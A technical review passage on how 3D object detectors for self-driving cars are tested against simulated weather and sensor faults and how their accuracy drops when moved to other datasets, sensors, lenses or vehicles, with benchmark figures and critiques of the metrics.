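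## Simulated weather and sensor faults: the corruption benchmarks

Corruption benchmarks measure how well a detector handles *corruptions*, which are simulated disturbances such as fog, blur or lost lidar beams. Researchers add the disturbance to a clean labelled recording and run the detector on both versions. The road, the traffic and the labels stay the same, so any difference in score comes from the disturbance. Crash records can't provide a similar comparison, because they don't show how the same car would have fared on the same road in clear air. However, a good score on simulated fog doesn't guarantee that the detector will work in real fog.

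### How the benchmarks damage a recording

*Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) simulates 27 corruptions at five severities each, in five groups: weather, sensor, motion, object and alignment. It applies them to the validation sets of KITTI and nuScenes to create KITTI-C and nuScenes-C. The training data stays clean, so under the intended protocol a detector is not trained on any of the corruptions it is tested on.

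nuScenes-C includes all 27 corruptions and KITTI-C only 24. KITTI detectors usually take in just a 90-degree wedge in front of the car, so a corruption that narrows the lidar's field of view makes little sense there, and the dataset lacks the position and timing data that two others need. Even so, KITTI's 3,769 validation frames become about 452,000.

When simulating fog, for example, the programs treat lidar and camera data differently. For lidar, the program weakens each return exponentially with distance, as real fog does, using an extinction coefficient between 0.005 and 0.06 per metre (a visibility of roughly 600 m down to 50 m). Where the echo from droplets would be stronger than the weakened return, the program replaces the real point with a false one. For cameras, the program applies a fog filter from an image-editing library and adds a grey layer that is 10% to 50% opaque. This layer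 reduces the contrast of a car 10 m away and a car 50 m away by the same proportion, whereas real fog reduces the contrast of the distant car far more.

Dong and colleagues set the severities so that a person could still make out the objects, except in two corruptions that delete whole regions of lidar points. The benchmark therefore covers objects that are hard to see, such as a car faintly visible in fog, but mostly leaves out objects that are completely hidden, such as a truck behind thick smoke.

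*Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested eight lidar detectors and found that corruptions lowered their accuracy by about 11% on average and led to many false detections. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 34 lidar models, including segmentation models, which assign a class to every point instead of drawing boxes. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five detectors that combine camera and lidar.

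| Benchmark | Sensors | Corruptions | Severities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Lidar | 25 | 6 |
| KITTI-C and nuScenes-C | Camera, lidar or both | 24 and 27 | 5 |
| Robo3D | Lidar | 8 | 3 |
| MultiCorrupt | Camera and lidar together | 10 | 3 |

MultiCorrupt specifies fog by visibility (300, 150 and 50 m) and derives the image fog from the lidar fog's parameters, so the simulated weather is roughly the same for both sensors. The five settings of the camera filter in nuScenes-C have no physical unit. Kong and colleagues also named two of their test sets KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, but scores from the two projects are not interchangeable.

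### Why each kind of fault harms a detector

Snow and rain, like fog, weaken lidar returns and add false ones. Kong and colleagues also simulate wet ground, where a film of water absorbs or deflects part of the pulse, so road points disappear. On KITTI-C, simulated snow lowers the car AP of SECOND, a lidar detector, from 81.6 to 52.3. On nuScenes-C, it lowers the mAP of CenterPoint, another lidar detector, only from 59.3 to 55.9.

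Dong and colleagues think the difference arises because nuScenes already contains rain, which prepares its detectors for bad weather. That is plausible, but they also used different snow simulators for the two datasets, and KITTI's matching rule can reject a slightly misplaced box that nuScenes accepts.

The published tables for KITTI-C lead with results for cars, and detectors can do much worse on pedestrians. In simulated fog, SECOND still reaches 74.1 AP on cars, but its AP on pedestrians falls from 51.1 to 3.1.

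Sensor faults include missing points, random noise in the measured distances, and *crosstalk*, in which one car's lidar picks up pulses from another's. Most of them reduce detection accuracy only slightly. When the program deletes 6% to 30% of the lidar points, CenterPoint's mAP falls by less than 1 point, probably because ordinary lidar data is already sparse.

The large exception is the narrowed field of view, which leaves the lidar with between 90 and 210 degrees of its circle, 42% on average. CenterPoint keeps 35% of its mAP. Most of this loss is unavoidable for a lidar detector, since the labels outside the remaining view still count. The result for BEVFusion, which combines lidar with six cameras, is more worrying. Its mAP drops from 68.5 to 27.2 even though its cameras still cover the full circle. BEVFormer scores 41.7 on the clean data with cameras alone, so BEVFusion evidently can't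 fall back on its cameras where lidar is missing.

A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 m in the tenth of a second a lidar takes to complete a turn, so software shifts the points to where they would have been had the car stood still. If the software misjudges the car's motion, it puts the points in the wrong place. Simulated errors of this kind cut CenterPoint's mAP from 59.3 to 11.0, its worst result on nuScenes-C. But the simulated errors are harsh. The noise in the rotation matrix goes up to 0.1, and a rotation error of 0.1 radians would move a point 40 m away by 4 m, the loosest matching distance nuScenes allows, so a detector could box the displaced points perfectly and still fail to match the label.

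Another motion corruption smears a fast-moving object by up to 0.6 m along its length, which is a modest share of a car's length but about the whole width of a pedestrian. This lowers SECOND's AP on KITTI-C from 81.6 to 52.7 for cars and from 51.1 to 3.6 for pedestrians.

The object group simulates dark paint, partial occlusion and unusual shapes. Dark surfaces return little laser light, so the program removes points from inside the object's box. Deformation lowers accuracy more, and shearing each car's points so that its outline leans halves SECOND's AP to 41.6. The detector has learned the proportions of ordinary cars, and a leaning outline also makes it less clear where the box should be.

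Alignment faults affect detectors that combine sensors. If a bump shifts the camera slightly, the software looks up the colours for a lidar point in the wrong part of the picture. On KITTI-C, this lowers the AP of Focals Conv, a camera-and-lidar detector, from 85.9 to 43.0. nuScenes-C simulates timing faults by repeating data up to ten frames old from one sensor. The lidar turns 20 times a second, so ten frames take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h moves 7 m. This fault lowers BEVFusion's mAP to 49.0.

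Two benchmarks can use the same name for corruptions of very different difficulty. On nuScenes-C, spatial misalignment lowers BEVFusion's NDS only from 71.40 to 71.35. On MultiCorrupt, BEVFusion keeps only about 71% of its NDS under spatial misalignment. MultiCorrupt applies offsets of 1 to 3 degrees to between 20% and 60% of the data, whereas nuScenes-C adds random noise to the matrix that links the camera and lidar.

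### Two answers to "which detector is more robust?"

Dong and colleagues average a detector's AP over all corruptions c in the set C and all five severities s:

AP_cor = (1/|C|) × Σ_c [ (1/5) × Σ_s AP_(c,s) ]

They then express the loss as a share of the clean score, the *relative corruption error*:

RCE = (AP_clean − AP_cor) / AP_clean

Suppose corruption lowers detector A's score from 60 to 45 AP and detector B's from 50 to 42. A loses 25% of its score and B loses 16%, so B is more robust by relative loss, but A still scores higher on the corrupted data.

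The other benchmarks use both kinds of score. MultiCorrupt's *resistance ability* and Robo3D's *resilience rate* are both the share of the clean score that remains under corruption. Robo3D's main score, the *corruption error*, instead divides a detector's shortfall from a perfect score by a baseline detector's. With A as the baseline, B gets 100 × (1 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.45), or about 105, and lower is better.

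| Score | A | B | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP in the corrupted test | 45 | 42 | A |
| Relative corruption error | 25% | 16% | B |
| Resistance ability or resilience rate | 75% | 84% | B |
| Corruption error, with A as baseline | 100 | 105 | A |

Real detectors show the same reversal. On nuScenes-C, PointPillars loses slightly less of its mAP than CenterPoint (15.4% against 16.0%), but it ends at 23.4 and CenterPoint at 49.8. The smaller relative loss is therefore not a good reason to choose PointPillars for a car. Relative loss is useful for estimating how far a clean score overstates performance in bad conditions.

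Dong and colleagues conclude that detectors with higher clean scores are generally more robust, while Kong and colleagues warn that some of the detectors with the highest clean scores are becoming less resilient. These conclusions can both be true because the first rests mainly on the score that remains after corruption and the second on the share of the clean score retained.

### Cameras, lidar and both together

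On nuScenes-C, the four camera detectors lose between 45% and 57% of their mAP on average, and the lidar and combined detectors lose less than 20%. These averages cover different tests, since lidar noise can't affect a camera detector, and Dong and colleagues warn against comparing them directly. Eight corruptions affect both sensors: the four kinds of weather, moving objects, and the three deformations of shape. Averaged over these eight, the camera detector BEVFormer still loses more of its mAP (39%) than the lidar detector CenterPoint (14%) or the combined detector BEVFusion (11%).

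BEVFormer's mAP falls from 41.7 to 5.7 in simulated snow, but the image filter may represent a far heavier storm than the lidar simulation does, so these results don't establish that real snow harms cameras so much more than lidar.

Combining sensors doesn't always help either. Under the four kinds of weather in KITTI-C, the lidar detector PV-RCNN averages 65.8 AP, while Focals Conv, which adds a camera, averages only 50.4. Across the other 15 corruptions that affect lidar, Focals Conv leads by 76.9 to 74.4. A second sensor helps when only the first is degraded, but when both are, poor camera images can make a detector less accurate than it would be with lidar alone.

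How a detector combines its sensors also matters. Beemelmanns and colleagues found that TransFusion, which makes its initial object predictions from lidar alone, kept 98.5% of its NDS when camera frames went missing but only 63% when they cut the lidar from 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4. DeepInteraction, which mixes the two data streams early, kept 58% in fog. CMT did best overall, keeping 86.5% across all ten corruptions. It keeps the two streams separate for longer, and its developers trained it with one sensor's data randomly missing. The five detectors differ in many ways, so the experiment can't establish how much each design choice contributed.

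The scores have since risen sharply. In September 2026 Song and colleagues published results for RoboDistill, a detector that takes its image features from SAM, a large model trained to outline objects in 11 million varied images. They also tested single-sensor versions.

| mAP on nuScenes-C | Clean | Snow | Fog | Narrowed lidar view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, camera | 41.7 | 5.7 | 32.8 | – |
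| RoboDistill, camera | 53.3 | 51.0 | 51.1 | – |
| CenterPoint, lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 43.8 | 20.8 |
| RoboDistill, lidar | 65.1 | 65.0 | 63.9 | 47.3 |
| BEVFusion, both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| RoboDistill, both | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 47.3 |

Simulated snow, which nearly blinded BEVFormer, now costs the camera version of RoboDistill about 2 points. The narrowed lidar view remains a weakness. There the full system scores no better than its lidar version, and worse than the camera version does on clean data. (One row of the published results is doubtful. It reports identical scores on KITTI-C and nuScenes-C for errors in motion correction, a corruption that the original KITTI-C doesn't contain.)

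RoboDistill trades speed for robustness. Its largest version processes 3 frames a second on a data-centre graphics processor, so a car at 100 km/h would travel 9 m between results. The smallest version processes 5.8 frames a second and loses less than half a point of mAP on clean data.

### Training on the test's own corruptions

General methods for making training data more varied have helped some models and hurt others. Dong and colleagues tried three that rearrange or delete lidar points. The best raised SECOND's average on KITTI-C from 70.5 to 71.3, but all three lowered PV-RCNN's by more than 4 points. Kong and colleagues had more success with segmentation models. Mixing pieces of different scenes cut one model's corruption error from 100 to 86. The share of its clean score that it kept under corruption rose only from 81.9% to 84.7%, so much of the improvement came from the model being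 better overall.

RoboDistill takes a more direct approach. Before training the detector, it corrupts driving images from datasets including KITTI and nuScenes, hides 75% of each image, and trains the network to reconstruct the clean original. It uses the corruption types that Dong and colleagues defined, at all five severities, so the network learns to handle the same types of corruption that the benchmark later tests.

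In the paper's own comparison, the detector with SAM's original training scores 56.8 AP in simulated rain on KITTI-C. With the extra pretraining, it scores 86.8, close to its score of 88.1 on clean data. In simulated fog, the extra pretraining raises the score from 69.3 to 85.8. The gain is less than 1 point when the program deletes lidar points, which image training cannot simulate.

Training on simulated weather is sensible and may well help on real roads, but these scores no longer measure how the detector handles a disturbance absent from its training. They may partly measure how well it has learned the look of one particular fog filter. A stricter test would leave one corruption out of the pretraining and score the detector on it. Real weather, such as the fog in the DENSE recordings that He and colleagues used, with a visibility of 20 to 100 m, is a stricter test still.

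### Confidence values under corruption and in a new city

A detector may find fewer objects in snow and still be useful if its confidence falls to match. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested this with a camera detector, PETR, and a similar lidar detector. They measured the *detection expected calibration error* (D-ECE), which sorts detections into bins by confidence and compares the mean confidence s_b in each bin with the share of detections that are correct, π_b:

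D-ECE = Σ_b w_b × |s_b − π_b|

Here w_b is the share of all detections that fall into bin b. If the detections in a bin have a mean confidence of 0.70 and 55% of them are correct, the bin's gap is 15 percentage points, which is then multiplied by w_b.

A common remedy is to recalibrate the detector after training. *Isotonic regression* learns a rising, step-shaped curve that maps each raw confidence score to the success rate observed on held-out recordings. A separate curve for each class works best. Recalibration hardly changes the order of detections within a class, so mAP stays almost the same.

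But the curve is reliable only if new data resembles the held-out recordings, so the researchers added a measure of familiarity. PETR represents each possible object as a list of 256 numbers. A second model learns which lists are typical of correct detections in the training data, and the software adjusts each detection's confidence according to how typical its list is. The researchers tested this method on MultiCorrupt's simulated faults and on a real change of location, training and calibrating a camera detector in Boston and testing it in Singapore.

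| D-ECE, lower is better | No recalibration | Isotonic regression by class | The same, with familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, clean | 8.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Camera, corrupted | 13.0% | 7.4% | 7.2% |
| Lidar, clean | 15.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Lidar, corrupted | 22.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |
| Camera, Boston to Singapore | 10.1% | 5.1% | 3.6% |

Corruption raises the recalibrated lidar detector's error almost fourfold, from 1.9% to 7.1%. Recalibration is still worth doing, since the error without it is 22.5%. The familiarity measure helps little under simulated corruption but more in Singapore, where it removes almost a third of the remaining error. The Singapore result comes from one pair of cities and one detector, so the larger gain may not carry over to others.

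The figures for corrupted data are averages over all ten corruptions and three severities. D-ECE also leaves out any object that the detector missed entirely, such as a truck hidden by fog.

### Do simulated faults predict real ones?

nuScenes allows a direct check, because some of its scenes took place in real rain. Dong and colleagues compared scores on those scenes with scores in simulated rain.

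| mAP | Real sunny scenes | Real rainy scenes | Simulated rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, camera | 41.0 | 44.0 | 25.0 |
| CenterPoint, lidar | 56.0 | 54.2 | 56.1 |
| BEVFusion, both | 67.2 | 68.7 | 66.1 |

The simulation is about right for the lidar and combined detectors but badly wrong for the camera detector, BEVFormer, which loses 40% of its clean mAP in simulated rain but scores slightly higher in real rain than in sunshine. The real scenes don't isolate the effect of rain either, because they contain different traffic and the training set includes rain. Dong and colleagues defend the benchmark by arguing that the detectors keep roughly the same order. This supports using it to rank camera detectors, but not to predict how much mAP one will lose in real rain.

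The strong sunlight test is also doubtful. The program pastes a sun 30 to 70 pixels wide into the image, and BEVFormer's score barely changes (41.65 before, 41.68 after). Real glare can saturate a large part of the image sensor, so this result isn't evidence that the detector can handle it.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, but for image segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. This task involves no lidar, distances or 3D boxes. The study scored many networks trained on Cityscapes, each on Cityscapes images with 15 simulated corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real driving images in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

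The *Pearson correlation* between the two sets of scores was 0.759, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Agnihotri and colleagues therefore call simulated corruptions a reliable proxy for relative comparisons. The correlation for single conditions varied much more.

| Simulated condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
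| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Simulated frost, which overlays a picture of ice crystals on the image, predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did. The brightness result is less surprising, because that corruption lightens images while night darkens them.

Even the strong average correlation may have nothing to do with weather, because better networks tend to score higher on every test. Ruling this out would require comparing networks with similar clean scores. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. If every network lost 20 points in simulated snow and 40 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect even though the simulation understated the loss by half.

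Benchmark scores also depend on which severity settings are used and how they are weighted. Agnihotri and colleagues used only the middle setting of five, because earlier work had found the first too weak and the last too strong for the task. Dong and colleagues average over all five with equal weight. If a detector scores 60, 58, 50, 30 and 10 as fog thickens through the five settings, its plain average is 41.6. But if 60% of foggy driving is at the lightest setting, and 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% at the next four, its expected score is 56.8. The plain average therefore understates the detector's performance in typical fog and overstates it in the thickest fog.

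The settings also differ between benchmarks. Snowfall ranges from 5 to 70 mm an hour in MultiCorrupt and from 0.2 to 7.3 mm an hour in nuScenes-C. If both simulators define the rate in the same way, MultiCorrupt's lightest snow is close to nuScenes-C's heaviest.

The choice of corruptions also determines how much each type counts in the average score. Of the 27 corruptions in nuScenes-C, 4 are weather and 10 are sensor faults, so a rare kind of lidar noise counts as much as fog. The lidar detector PV-RCNN ranks above the combined detector Focals Conv if weather has a large weight, and below it if weather has a small one. Agnihotri and colleagues also propose scoring a network by its worst corruption. This avoids the choice of weights, and it correlated slightly better with results on the real images than the average did, but one badly designed corruption can determine the score.

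The benchmarks mostly apply one fault at a time, but a winter drive can combine falling snow, a dirty lens and a lidar with blocked beams. Kong and colleagues list this as a limitation of Robo3D. Dong and colleagues tested one combination by adding noise to both the camera and lidar inputs of Focals Conv. The detector lost only about 4 to 5 points of AP when one sensor was noisy, because the other made up for much of the damage, but it did worse than lidar-only detectors when both were noisy.

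## Detectors moved to another country, camera or vehicle

A detector can lose most of its accuracy when it moves to a country with larger cars or to a vehicle with a different camera, even in clear weather with every sensor working. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, an early and broad study, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured this loss. They converted five datasets to one format: KITTI, nuScenes, Waymo Open, the first version of Argoverse (Miami and Pittsburgh) and Lyft Level 5 (Palo Alto). They trained two lidar detectors on each dataset separately and tested every trained detector on all five, counting only cars within 70 m in the front camera's view.

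### Small cars and large cars

One of the two detectors, PointRCNN, scored 12.3 AP on Waymo when trained on KITTI, compared with 67.9 when trained on Waymo. The gap was about as large in the other direction, where it scored 13.2 on KITTI when trained on Waymo and 68.9 when trained on KITTI.

The detectors trained on other datasets found most of the cars in KITTI, but scored lower because their boxes fitted badly. When Wang and colleagues lowered the IoU required for a match from 0.7 to 0.4, these detectors did about as well as detectors trained on KITTI. Much of the misfit was in the size of the boxes. The average labelled car is 3.89 m long, 1.62 m wide and 1.53 m high in KITTI, and 4.80 m, 2.11 m and 1.79 m in Waymo. A detector has to estimate each car's hidden sides from the cars it was trained on.

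Suppose a detector from Germany draws a box of 3.9 by 1.6 by 1.5 m in the exact centre of an American car of 4.8 by 2.1 by 1.8 m. The small box lies wholly inside the large one, so the IoU is simply the ratio of their volumes:

IoU = (3.9 × 1.6 × 1.5) / (4.8 × 2.1 × 1.8) = 9.36 / 18.14 ≈ 0.52

The box has 81% of the true length, 76% of the width and 83% of the height. It would pass the 0.7 threshold with any one of these errors alone, but it fails with all three.

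To measure the effect of size, the team gave each detected car its true dimensions without changing its position or heading. Local detectors also improve with this correction, so a fair comparison applies it to both local and moved detectors.

| 3D AP for cars | Moved detector | Local detector | Moved, with true sizes | Local, with true sizes | Share of the gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
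| KITTI to Waymo | 12.3 | 67.9 | 63.0 | 74.4 | 79% |
| Waymo to KITTI | 13.2 | 68.9 | 60.6 | 72.6 | 78% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 10.7 | 68.9 | 47.3 | 72.6 | 57% |
| KITTI to nuScenes | 8.3 | 21.2 | 18.2 | 25.4 | 44% |
| Lyft to KITTI | 34.3 | 68.9 | 49.4 | 72.6 | 33% |

Wang and colleagues call car size the single dominant factor in the accuracy gap between datasets. This holds for KITTI and Waymo, but for some other pairs of datasets, more than half of the gap remains after correcting for size. Size also did not cause the accuracy loss of Waymo's detectors in Kirkland, Washington.

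The physical size of cars explains only part of the size gap between datasets. Sales figures that the team collected put the average new car at 1.79 m wide in Germany and 1.93 m in the United States, a difference of 0.14 m, but the labelled boxes in KITTI and the American datasets differ by 0.37 m. Some of the excess probably comes from labelling rules, and this part of the gap is concept shift. Waymo's vehicle class includes trucks and buses, which raises its averages, and nuScenes labels some Ford F-Series pickups as trucks where Argoverse labels them as cars.

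### Which of the lost points matter for safety

The undersized box in the example puts the near bumper 0.45 m farther away than it is, and each side 0.25 m too far in. These errors hardly matter for a car following 40 m behind, but a car that plans to pass a parked van with 0.5 m of clearance would have only 0.25 m. A detector trained on Waymo data would tend to draw oversized boxes in Germany, so the car may not take a gap that it could safely use.

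IoU doesn't distinguish these cases. A small box that fits the car's near faces exactly and is too short only on the far side still lies inside the true box, so its IoU is still 0.52. The centre-distance rule in nuScenes favours the centred box, which is the worse one, because it has no position error. The centre of the box with correct near faces is 0.51 m off, which fails the strictest threshold.

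*Detect Closer Surfaces that can be Seen* (2024) proposes two scores that give weight to the surfaces of other vehicles nearest the sensor car, and adds a component that trains detectors to place those surfaces accurately. These scores depend less on differences in car size between datasets and are better suited to judging whether a car will hit something. However, a planner still needs the full length of a vehicle to decide whether its own car can pull in ahead.

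Most of the points lost between KITTI and Waymo thus come from errors of tens of centimetres. A moved detector makes a more serious error when it misses a car altogether or places it many metres from its true position, and differences between sensors can cause both.

### A different lidar, or the same one mounted higher

A lidar sends out its beams at fixed vertical angles, so the rows of points spread apart with distance. The lidar has 64 beams in KITTI, 32 in nuScenes, and 40 in ONCE, a Chinese dataset, according to *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection* (2025). If 64 beams cover 28 degrees evenly, the rows are 0.31 m apart at a distance of 40 m, and about five of them cross a car 1.5 m high. With 32 beams over the same angle, the rows are 0.63 m apart, and only two or three cross the car.

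Sparser data also has a different pattern. A car 20 m from the 32-beam lidar gets as many rows of points as a car 40 m from the 64-beam one, but each row has about twice as many points because the nearer car spans twice the horizontal angle. Cars in the 64-beam training data don't have this combination of row count and points per row at any distance.

Poor lidar data seems to do more harm in testing than in training. PointRCNN trained on nuScenes scored 21.2 AP on that dataset and 30.8 on Waymo, where each car has about ten times as many points. A detector can therefore score higher on a new dataset simply because the sensor is better.

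Mounting height has a separate effect because lidar detectors usually report positions relative to the sensor. If the lidar was 1.7 m above the road during training, the middle of a car 1.5 m high was always about 0.95 m below it. On a taller vehicle with the lidar at 2.0 m, the middle is 1.25 m below. A detector that still places it 0.95 m below draws the box 0.3 m too high. This reduces the IoU to 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67, which is too low for a match even if everything else is perfect, although the box is still correct when seen from above.

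*Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) tests an extreme change of vehicle. Its dataset, Pi3DET, contains lidar recordings from a car, a drone and a four-legged robot that walks close to the ground and tilts by up to 20 degrees. PV-RCNN, trained on the car's recordings, scored 63.3 AP in bird's-eye view and 56.6 in full 3D on the car, but 45.2 and 22.9 on the robot. The much larger loss in 3D is consistent with errors in height, though the tilting also contributes.

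### A different lens

A camera detector has a harder problem, because its estimate of distance depends on the lens. For an object of real height H that is h pixels high in the image, the distance is

Z = f × H / h

where f is the focal length in pixels. Through a lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m high at 50 m spans 1,000 × 1.5 / 50 = 30 pixels. A network trained only on pictures from this camera can learn to treat 30 pixels as 50 m, without ever representing the focal length.

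With a focal length of 1,250 pixels, a car 50 m away spans 37.5 pixels, and the network places it at 40 m, which makes the automated vehicle brake early. With a focal length of 800 pixels, the same car spans 24 pixels, and the network places it at 62.5 m. This second error is dangerous because the vehicle has 12.5 m less road to stop in than the network estimates.

Under the formula, a size bias also causes a distance error. A single-camera detector that assumes Waymo's average car height of 1.79 m would place a 1.53 m tall KITTI car at about 58 m when it is 50 m away. The wrong height can thus shift the estimated position of the whole car, whereas with lidar a wrong size assumption distorts the box but leaves the measured near side in place.

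These errors grow in proportion to distance. With the 1,250-pixel lens the estimate is 20% short, so beyond 20 m it is off by more than 4 m, the loosest matching distance in nuScenes. This helps to explain how badly camera detectors transfer. Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, moved BEVDepth, a detector that uses several cameras, between nuScenes, Waymo and Lyft:

| mAP for vehicles | Moved unchanged | Adapted with CoIn3D | Trained on the target |
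|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes to Waymo | 4.0 | 38.1 | 55.2 |
| Waymo to nuScenes | 3.2 | 34.9 | 47.5 |
| nuScenes to Lyft | 11.2 | 37.5 | 60.2 |
| Lyft to nuScenes | 10.2 | 30.3 | 47.5 |

CoIn3D divides the network's image features by the square of the focal length, because an object photographed with twice the focal length covers four times as many pixels. It also gives the network maps of each pixel's viewing direction and of the distance to the ground at each pixel, assuming the ground is flat. During training, it renders the source scenes as they would appear from other cameras. When detectors trained on nuScenes were tested on Waymo, mAP was 4.1 with the rendered views alone. Adding the focal-length correction raised it to 33.2, and adding the maps raised it to 38.1. The tests merged all vehicles into one class and left out pedestrians.

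Even small calibration errors can make detectors much less accurate. Zhang, Kumar and Liu (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic-Aware Monocular 3D Object Detection*, resized KITTI images to imitate different lenses and gave single-camera detectors a slightly wrong focal length. An error of 15 pixels in 750, or 2%, lowered the AP of one detector, MonoCoP, from 22.5 to 15.4. At 34 m, an error of this size shifts a car's estimated position by about 0.7 m, which is the most that the 0.7 IoU threshold allows for a car 3.9 m long.

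Their own detector, MonoIA, fell from 24.1 to 19.0 in the same test. It represents each focal length using a language model's descriptions of how that lens changes a picture. The benefit is clearest when training data comes from several cameras. Adding nuScenes to the KITTI training data lowered MonoCoP's score on KITTI from 24.0 to 17.3, because the same number of pixels now corresponded to two different distances. The same addition raised MonoIA's score from 24.4 to 26.5, and adding Waymo as well raised it to 28.9.

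### Camera height and angle

A detector can also judge distance from the point where the tyres touch the road. On flat ground, with a level camera at height H_c, a point v pixels below the horizon is at a distance of

Z = f × H_c / v

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the camera 1.5 m above the road, the tyres of a car 50 m away appear 30 pixels below the horizon. With the camera at 2.0 m, they appear 40 pixels below the horizon, and a network that has learned the old height would estimate the car's distance as 37.5 m.

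Tilt has a stronger effect at long range. If the nose of the car dips by half a degree under braking, the whole scene moves up by about 9 pixels. The tyres are then only 21 pixels below where the horizon used to be, which corresponds to a distance of about 70 m. A network may avoid part of this error if it finds the true horizon in the image.

*CHARM3R* (2025) shows that when camera height changes, the depth a network predicts directly and the depth it derives from the ground shift in opposite directions. CHARM3R averages the two so that the errors partly cancel. *Generalizing Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025), which includes the same work, identifies depth as the main source of the accuracy loss. It reports the best results so far on data from the CARLA driving simulator, but notes that averaging does not fully solve the problem.

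### What each adaptation needs from the new domain

| Method | What it needs | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Size correction | Average dimensions of each class | Sparser points, a shifted viewpoint |
| Lidar resampling | The new lidar's beam layout | Different objects and labelling rules |
| Use of camera parameters | Focal length, position and angle of each camera | Unfamiliar objects |
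| Self-training | Many unlabelled recordings | Objects the first detector never finds |
| Fine-tuning | A few labelled scenes | Classes missing from those scenes |

Wang and colleagues corrected for differences in car size by stretching or shrinking each labelled car in the source recordings, along with the lidar points inside it, by the difference between the two datasets' average car dimensions. They then trained the detector further on the altered data. This raised the score of a detector trained on KITTI and tested on Waymo from 12.3 to 49.4. Fine-tuning on ten labelled Waymo scenes did slightly better, at 55.3. Adding the size difference directly to the detector's output boxes lowered the score from Waymo to KITTI from 13.2 to 3.7, because the detector had already adjusted its boxes a little to the smaller KITTI cars and the addition overcorrected them.

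Some detectors start from a template box, or anchor, whose size can be corrected at test time without retraining. *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D* (2024) tested nine lidar detectors and found this correction crucial for moves between places.

Lidar resampling changes the density of the points to match another sensor, for example by deleting every second beam of a 64-beam recording. Increasing the density is harder, because software has to invent points that the sensor never measured. Wang and colleagues tried a simple version of resampling, giving their second detector, PIXOR, a fixed number of points per scene. This raised its bird's-eye-view score on KITTI from 10.0 to 23.8 when it was trained on Waymo, but lowered the score from 30.3 to 12.6 when it was trained on nuScenes. *SimFuse3D* (2026) describes a newer method, DTS, which combines beam resampling with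 training for consistent results at different densities.

Self-training, in which a detector learns from its own pseudo-labels for the new domain, does not require knowing what has changed. *ST3D* (2021) applied it to lidar detectors. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* compares self-training with size correction for a move from nuScenes to KITTI, using the SECOND-IoU detector throughout. The paper's own method, Pi3DET-Net, also trains the network to produce similar internal features in both domains.

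| 3D AP on KITTI | Cars | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on nuScenes, unchanged | 17.9 | 34.6 | 11.1 |
| Size correction | 21.2 | 34.4 | 5.7 |
| ST3D | 54.1 | 42.6 | 21.2 |
| ST3D with size correction | 62.6 | 40.5 | 11.3 |
| Pi3DET-Net | 70.2 | 43.4 | 25.7 |
| Trained on KITTI | 73.5 | 41.3 | 60.3 |

The best method closes 94% of the gap to the local detector for cars, but only 30% for cyclists. Size correction halves the cyclist score, with or without self-training. A developer who looked only at the car results would add size correction to ST3D and make the detector much worse at finding cyclists, who are among the most vulnerable people on the road. Part of the cyclist gap may come from labelling rules, since nuScenes also puts boxes around bicycles without riders.

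*Test-time adaptation* adjusts the detector during use, using only the data the car is recording at that moment. *FIND* (2026), one such method, reports average gains of 3.2 points of 3D AP when detectors are moved between datasets, which is small compared with the gaps above.

### The RoboSense Challenge

The RoboSense Challenge, a 2025 competition held with the IROS robotics conference, tested several of these methods on data whose labels the entrants could not see. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes five tracks, two of them on 3D detection with lidar.

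In the first of these, teams trained a detector on simulated recordings and had to make it work with lidars in new positions on the vehicle. The baseline, a lidar-only version of BEVFusion, scored 60.5 mAP, and the winning team, LRP, scored 78.4. LRP's detector describes each small group of points by its average position and spread instead of by absolute coordinates, so it can't rely on cars appearing at the same height below the sensor. For objects beyond 30 m, where points are too sparse for this, LRP used an ordinary detector.

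The runner-up, Point Loom, reported that varying the lidar positions lowered the baseline's score from 87.9 to 63.0. Its own system, which merged several consecutive lidar sweeps and was trained on a mixture of positions, scored 90.4 with fixed positions and 74.6 with varied ones, narrowing the gap from 25 points to 16. Another team that used the same two techniques found that merging sweeps raised mAP from 60.5 to 72.9, while mixing positions added only 1.4 points.

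The organisers ranked entries by mAP, which hid large errors in speed and heading. LRP's speed estimates were off by an average of 2.57 m/s, compared with 0.58 m/s for Point Loom. Every entry, including the baseline, had an average heading error above 1 radian, or 57 degrees. The boxes were otherwise accurate to within about 0.1 m, so mismatched definitions of heading in the data may be partly responsible. If the errors are real, a planner would often predict the wrong direction of travel for cars.

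The other track used Pi3DET. Teams received labelled recordings from the car and unlabelled ones from the drone and, in the final phase, the quadruped. On the quadruped's recordings, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the baseline (PV-RCNN with a later version of ST3D) reached 28.5 AP for cars and 41.5 for pedestrians, a mean of 35.0. The winning team, Visionary, reached 64.2 and 52.9, a mean of 58.5.

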